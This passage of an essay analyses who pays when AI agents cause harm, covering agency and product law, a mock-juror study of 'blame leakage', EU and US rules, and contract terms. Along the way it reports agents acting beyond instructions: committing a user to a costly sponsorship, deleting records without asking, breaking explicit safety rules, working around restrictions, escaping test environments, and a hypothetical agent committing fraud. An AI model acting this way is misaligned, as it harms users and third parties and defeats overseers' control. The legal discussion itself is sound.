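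If the law treated an agent as its deployer's employee, the AI's share of the blame would also be added to the deployer's. Nguyen and colleagues mention a policy reason for treating agents this way. Otherwise, a company that replaced a clerk with an agent would escape liability for the same mistakes, which would give it one more reason to replace the clerk.

But vicarious liability requires a person who did wrong, and software can't owe anyone a duty of care. A court would have to extend the rule by analogy, and Desai and Riedl's objection to applying agency law directly to software would count against doing so. It is also unclear who the employer would be. An ordinary employer assigns a worker's tasks, trains the worker and can change how the worker behaves. Here, the restaurant owner gave the agent its task, while the company trained it and can change how it behaves.

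An employer can also escape liability if the employee was off on their own business, which lawyers call a "frolic". A driver who stops for coffee is still working, but one who takes the company van to another city to see a friend may not be. Yao suggests applying this distinction to agents that depart from the user's plan without checking. The user might then not be liable, and the victim could claim against the agent's maker for a defective product.

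The line can be hard to draw. In a case that Yao takes from the *New York Times*, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up spending nearly €4,000 to attend. Paying for a sponsorship is one way to get into an event, but few people would expect it to follow from a request for meetings. Because this dispute was about a promise, apparent authority matters too, but the same question would arise if the agent had injured somebody.

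Yao wants courts to settle such questions from the log of the user's instructions and the agent's steps, and to look for the point where the agent should have checked with its user. A log can show that the agent never asked Heyneman about the sponsorship, but not how much freedom the instruction to "arrange some meetings" was supposed to give it.

### Product liability

In a product liability claim, usually brought against the manufacturer, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The California judge Roger Traynor gave a well-known reason for this rule in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He argued that the manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers, while an injured person may have to bear it alone.

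The shop owner could argue that an agent is defective if it deletes business records without asking. American courts often judge a design by whether a safer one was feasible, which raises some of the questions about care again. The victims' side in *Benavides v. Tesla* made a similar argument, listing safety features that the car lacked.

It is often hard to say when an agent is defective. A brake that fails is clearly broken, but an agent that deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 tasks may be as reliable as any on the market. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product at all, and they generally don't allow product claims for purely financial losses. The shop might therefore be unable to recover its lost profits through a product claim, even if the agent was defective. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability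 rule for AI products, which would apply regardless of fault.

### What 199 mock jurors did with the AI's share

Real juries can't assign fault to an AI, so we can't tell from their verdicts whether jurors wanted to. Nguyen and colleagues therefore asked participants for two verdicts, one in which they could assign fault to the AI and one in which they couldn't. The 199 participants lived in the United States, had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a test on the meaning of legal fault. Each judged two of four stories, all involving a loss of $100,000.

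- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan makes recordings of an influencer's voice crying for help, one of them with an AI tool, and shares them online. A scammer uses one to trick her husband.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man passes on an AI's diet plan to a friend, with its warning about kidney conditions, and adds his own advice to fast. The friend has such a condition, ignores the warning and ends up in hospital.
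- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI. The company trains the AI on uploads by default, other users retrieve long excerpts, and the author loses a book deal.
- **Data loss:** The agent deletes the electronics shop's records.

In the first phase, jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In the second, they learned that an AI isn't a legal person and divided the fault among the other three. In the third, they learned how their percentages would translate into money and could revise them.

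About 36% of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two stories. The AI was given some fault in 40% of verdicts on the manuscript and 37% on the data loss, but only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet. The researchers wrote the kidnapping and diet stories so that the deployer did nothing to cause the harm.

Not all jurors who blamed the AI thought of it as independent. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but added that the AI could delete files only if the deploying company's settings allowed it. The second juror's blame for the AI sounds much more like criticism of the company.

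For the 97 verdicts in which the AI had received some fault, Nguyen and colleagues then checked who got that fault once the AI was excluded. They call it "blame leakage" when the fault goes to the user or victim instead of the deployer, and they measured it in two ways.

*Absolute leakage* assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's entire share of the blame. Any significant increase in the user's or victim's share counts as leakage, unless the other's share falls by at least as much. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17.

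*Proportional leakage* allows for the fact that the remaining shares have to add up to 100 again. If a juror simply scales up everyone's share by the same factor, the user's and victim's percentages rise, but the juror hasn't changed their mind about who was worse. Only an increase beyond that counts. This happened in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. (Nguyen and colleagues left out two verdicts that had given the AI all the fault, since there was nothing to scale up.)

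Three jurors who judged the manuscript story show the difference. All three started with 10% for the author, 40% for the company, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI. The first juror then gave the AI's 15 points to the company, so there was no leakage. The second split them among the other three in proportion to their shares, which is leakage only by the absolute measure. The third raised the author to 25% and the editor to 45% and lowered the company to 30%, which is leakage by both measures.

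The 27% is better evidence than the 73% that people shift blame towards users and victims. The 73% depends on the moral assumption that the deployer should answer for everything its AI does. Nguyen and colleagues use this assumption as a reference point but don't fully commit to it. It is doubtful in the kidnapping story, where nothing showed that the scammer had used the AI-made recording. But about three-quarters of the verdicts that blamed the AI came from the manuscript and data-loss stories, where the deployer had helped cause the harm.

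Even the lower figure may be too high. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some jurors may have changed their minds for reasons other than the AI's removal. Real jurors also talk to each other and hear from lawyers, and the victim's lawyer would surely tell them that the company built the AI. One mock juror made that connection without hearing from a lawyer, writing, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

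### What leakage costs the victim

Suppose the author in the manuscript story proves a loss of $100,000. Most American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. The table applies this rule to the three jurors' second verdicts. The last two columns show what the author gets if the editor has no money. In the first of these, each defendant pays only its own share. In the second, a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can be made to pay both shares.

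| What happened to the AI's 15% | Author / company / editor | Most the author can get | Editor can't pay, separate shares | Editor can't pay, 51% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company took it all | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| All three scaled up | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $47,000 |
| The author and editor took more than all of it | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

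Leakage to the author costs him $15,000 in the third row. If the editor is broke, leakage to the editor can cost the author much more, because the author can't collect that part of his loss. Under the 51% rule, even the second juror's seemingly neutral choice nearly halves the author's compensation, because it leaves the company just below the threshold.

A few states, including Maryland, still follow contributory negligence, a rule that gives nothing to a victim with any fault. There, the author would receive nothing in all three rows or on the jurors' first verdicts. Under that rule, leakage changes the result only for a victim the juror first considered faultless.

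When a rule has a threshold, jurors might adjust the facts to get a victim paid. In the third phase, a calculator showed jurors the payments as they typed. Only 10 of 258 verdicts from jurors who had learned about one of these rules crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who hadn't. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they moved verdicts about four percentage points in the victim's favour, which just reached significance.

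None of the few who crossed a threshold mentioned the money. One raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, newly assuming that the company had told the editor the manuscript would be safe. Another lowered the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to be paid, and repeated the previous explanation almost word for word.

Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users of generative AI "jointly and severally" liable, so that a victim could collect everything owed from either one, even one with only a small share of the fault. They argue that jurors are unlikely to exploit the rule by inventing fault for an innocent company. The data fit this but don't rule out a moderate effect, possibly as large as 15 points for the 51% rule.

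The proposal would help the author if the editor couldn't pay, but not if a juror had shifted blame to the author himself. In 23 of the 97 verdicts, jurors shifted blame only to the victim. The proposal would also be harsh on a small company that was 5% at fault and had to pay a bankrupt user's 85% share. Telling jurors that the deployer is responsible for whatever the AI did would address shifted blame more directly, much as the Pennsylvania court added the employee's share of fault to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test such an instruction.

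### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, settles several questions that American courts still face. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. An injured person has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the provider was careless. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from either.

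The directive covers injuries, damaged property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Someone injured by a defective self-driving car would be well protected, but many of the typical harms from agents fall outside the directive. If an agent marketed after that date wiped a drive like Tassos's, he could claim for his family photos but not for his clients' files. The shop's order records and PocketOS's bookings wouldn't be covered either, because they were business data. Nor would a bad investment or an insulting email, since neither causes the kinds of damage the directive lists.

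A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then offers it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer itself. This could matter to businesses that build their own agents on somebody else's model. Connecting a model to a few tools may not be a substantial modification, but retraining it might be, and courts will have to decide which changes count.

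### California's AB 316 and Colorado's new law

According to Yao, a California law called AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence in itself. In the data-loss case, neither the company nor the restaurant owner could defeat the claim merely by saying that the agent deleted the files on its own.

The defendants could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, that something else caused the loss, or that the shop owner should have kept backups. AB 316 doesn't specify how to divide fault between the developer and the user. It bars arguments like Matthias's, that nobody can be responsible for a machine that acts independently, but the victim still has to prove that a particular defendant was responsible.

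Colorado has gone further for discrimination cases about important decisions that automated systems have influenced. From January 2027, the state will divide fault in these cases between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the law addresses this division directly. The law wouldn't cover the shop's lost data, which had nothing to do with discrimination.

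### Washington and "rogue" agents

The most direct American statement about agents comes from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He reasoned that when a tool carries out an order, people don't ask "what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Ferguson added that when companies had described systems escaping human control, the audit trails later showed that the systems had followed instructions.

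AI agents don't always do only what someone told them. Brinsa notes that PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules, which the agent broke. The token it found allowed the deletion, though, so the agent never exceeded its access. Anthropic's own report described models that worked around restrictions when they couldn't finish a task. But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on agents following instructions, because a company that gives an agent the means to delete a database can be at fault for that even if it told the agent not to.

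Ferguson's position also has limits. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing service whose AI could produce fake customer reviews. Brinsa explains that Ferguson thought a company should be liable for its customers' misuse only if it knew, or had reason to know, that they would break the law. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025. Under Ferguson's approach, a developer might be liable for what it told its own agent to do, but not automatically for everything its customers do with an agent.

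None of this is a legal rule yet. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, over incidents in which agents got out of test environments. But Forkast says the FTC has yet to use its new AI policies against the behaviour of deployed agents. An FTC case also wouldn't necessarily compensate anyone, and people who have suffered a loss can't bring their own claims under the main law the FTC enforces.

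The White House also prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, also wants existing laws enforced against dangerous AI products (Common Dreams, *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*, 2026).

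Existing law may have a gap, though. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, covers people who access a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into a company's server while doing an innocent task, perhaps nobody intended the access. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are badly suited to such cases, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. Stanciuc quotes another, Gabriel Weil, warning that an agent might do something criminal by human standards, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

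That claim is probably too strong about compensation, since a victim of hacking could still sue for negligence. It is more convincing about punishment, and about victims who can't show that anyone was careless.

Members of Congress have proposed several changes.

| Proposal | What it would do | When a developer would have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Make developers liable for inadequate limits on their models' hacking skills | Only if the limits weren't reasonable |
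| Draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan | Make developers responsible for harm their AI causes | Even if they took reasonable care |
| AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 | Set up a registration system for agents, with the FTC as the main authority for those aimed at consumers | Mainly concerns registration and oversight |

Stanciuc describes the first two. Neither the senators' bill nor negligence law would help Haddad in the original version of his case, because nobody hacked anything and the company had been careful. Trahan's draft might help him, if it covers harms like his lost scan and lost pay.

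### How contracts move the loss to users

A verdict doesn't necessarily determine who pays in the end, because the company and its user usually have a contract. Terms of service can shift losses to the user in three ways.

An *indemnity* is a promise to repay someone for claims that other people bring against them. Suppose a jury in the data-loss case assigns 10% of the fault to the shop owner, 55% to the company and 35% to the restaurant owner. The company pays the shop $55,000 and the restaurant owner pays $35,000. If the restaurant owner had agreed to indemnify the company for claims arising from his use of the agent, the company could try to recover its $55,000 from him. If it succeeded, he would pay the whole $90,000, although the jury found the company more at fault.

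A *liability cap* limits what the user can recover. If the agent had deleted the restaurant's own records, a cap equal to a year's subscription might leave the owner with $240 for a loss of many thousands of dollars.

An *arbitration clause* moves a dispute from a court to a private arbitrator. It can apply even when the harm seems to have little to do with being a customer. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 because Bing's AI had confused him with a convicted terrorist. The court paused his case in October 2024 so it could go to arbitration.

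These terms generally bind only people who have agreed to them. The shop owner never accepted the company's terms for the agent, so the company couldn't use its cap against him. A stranger may therefore have a better claim than a paying customer who suffers the same loss. AB 316 doesn't change this, because it limits what defendants may argue in court and doesn't affect their contracts.

Courts can refuse to enforce very unfair terms, especially against consumers, and the EU directive doesn't let manufacturers use a contract to avoid liability to the people it protects. Small businesses usually have less protection than consumers. A restaurant that clicks "I agree" can't negotiate how to share a risk the way Microsoft and OpenAI can, but the law may still treat it as a business that should have read the terms.

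### Should developers pay for uses they can't foresee?

David Sacks, until recently one of the White House's main AI advisers, doubts that a developer can know exactly how people use its product. De Vynck's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* reports his argument that nobody holds Microsoft liable when a money launderer uses Excel, so nobody should blame an AI company when a criminal uses its technology. Industry lobbyists add that liability without fault would make it hard for American companies to innovate and would hold the country back in its competition with China.

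The Excel comparison works well if the user chose the crime. When Henry Brown ordered the AI to hack bank accounts, participants in Carro and Lagnado's studies blamed him far more than the AI. The comparison works badly if he asked only for money and the AI came up with the hacking, since a spreadsheet can't come up with a crime. Even when the user chooses the crime, the comparison is limited because a developer can train an agent to refuse an obviously criminal request, which Microsoft can't easily do with a spreadsheet.

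In a harder example from Weil, a business owner tells an agent to increase her company's profits, and it commits fraud. Weil would place ultimate liability on the technology's designers, because they understand the risks best and would have a strong reason to reduce them if they had to pay. But the owner also has some control. She chose a vague goal, could have checked where the new income came from, and would keep the profits if nobody sued. She would have less reason to check if only the designers had to pay.

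One way to divide the cost is by what each party controlled. Hennis gives the example of a sales team that asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records. The agent merges two that weren't duplicates, and one customer's history disappears. The developer is responsible for any fault in the merging software, and the team is responsible for letting the agent change records without a review and for not testing the instruction first. The same approach would make the business owner pay for ignoring suspicious profits and the developer pay for an agent that committed fraud without being asked to.

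Sacks is right that developers can't foresee every use, but this matters more for deciding who is to blame than for deciding who should pay. A large developer can't predict which customer's agent will delete the wrong files, but it can estimate from millions of tasks how often this happens and include the cost in its price. Traynor's reasoning about bottles therefore applies fairly well to AI agents.

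The argument for making developers pay applies less well to a developer that gives its model away. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer earns nothing from their use, can't switch it off and may not know who runs it. If it had to pay for all the resulting harm, it might stop releasing models, leaving users with fewer alternatives to the largest companies. A rule based on profit and control would put more of that cost on whoever turned the model into an agent and gave it access to other people's files. In a case like the attack on Scott Shambaugh, that could be one anonymous person with no insurance, and the victim might still recover nothing.
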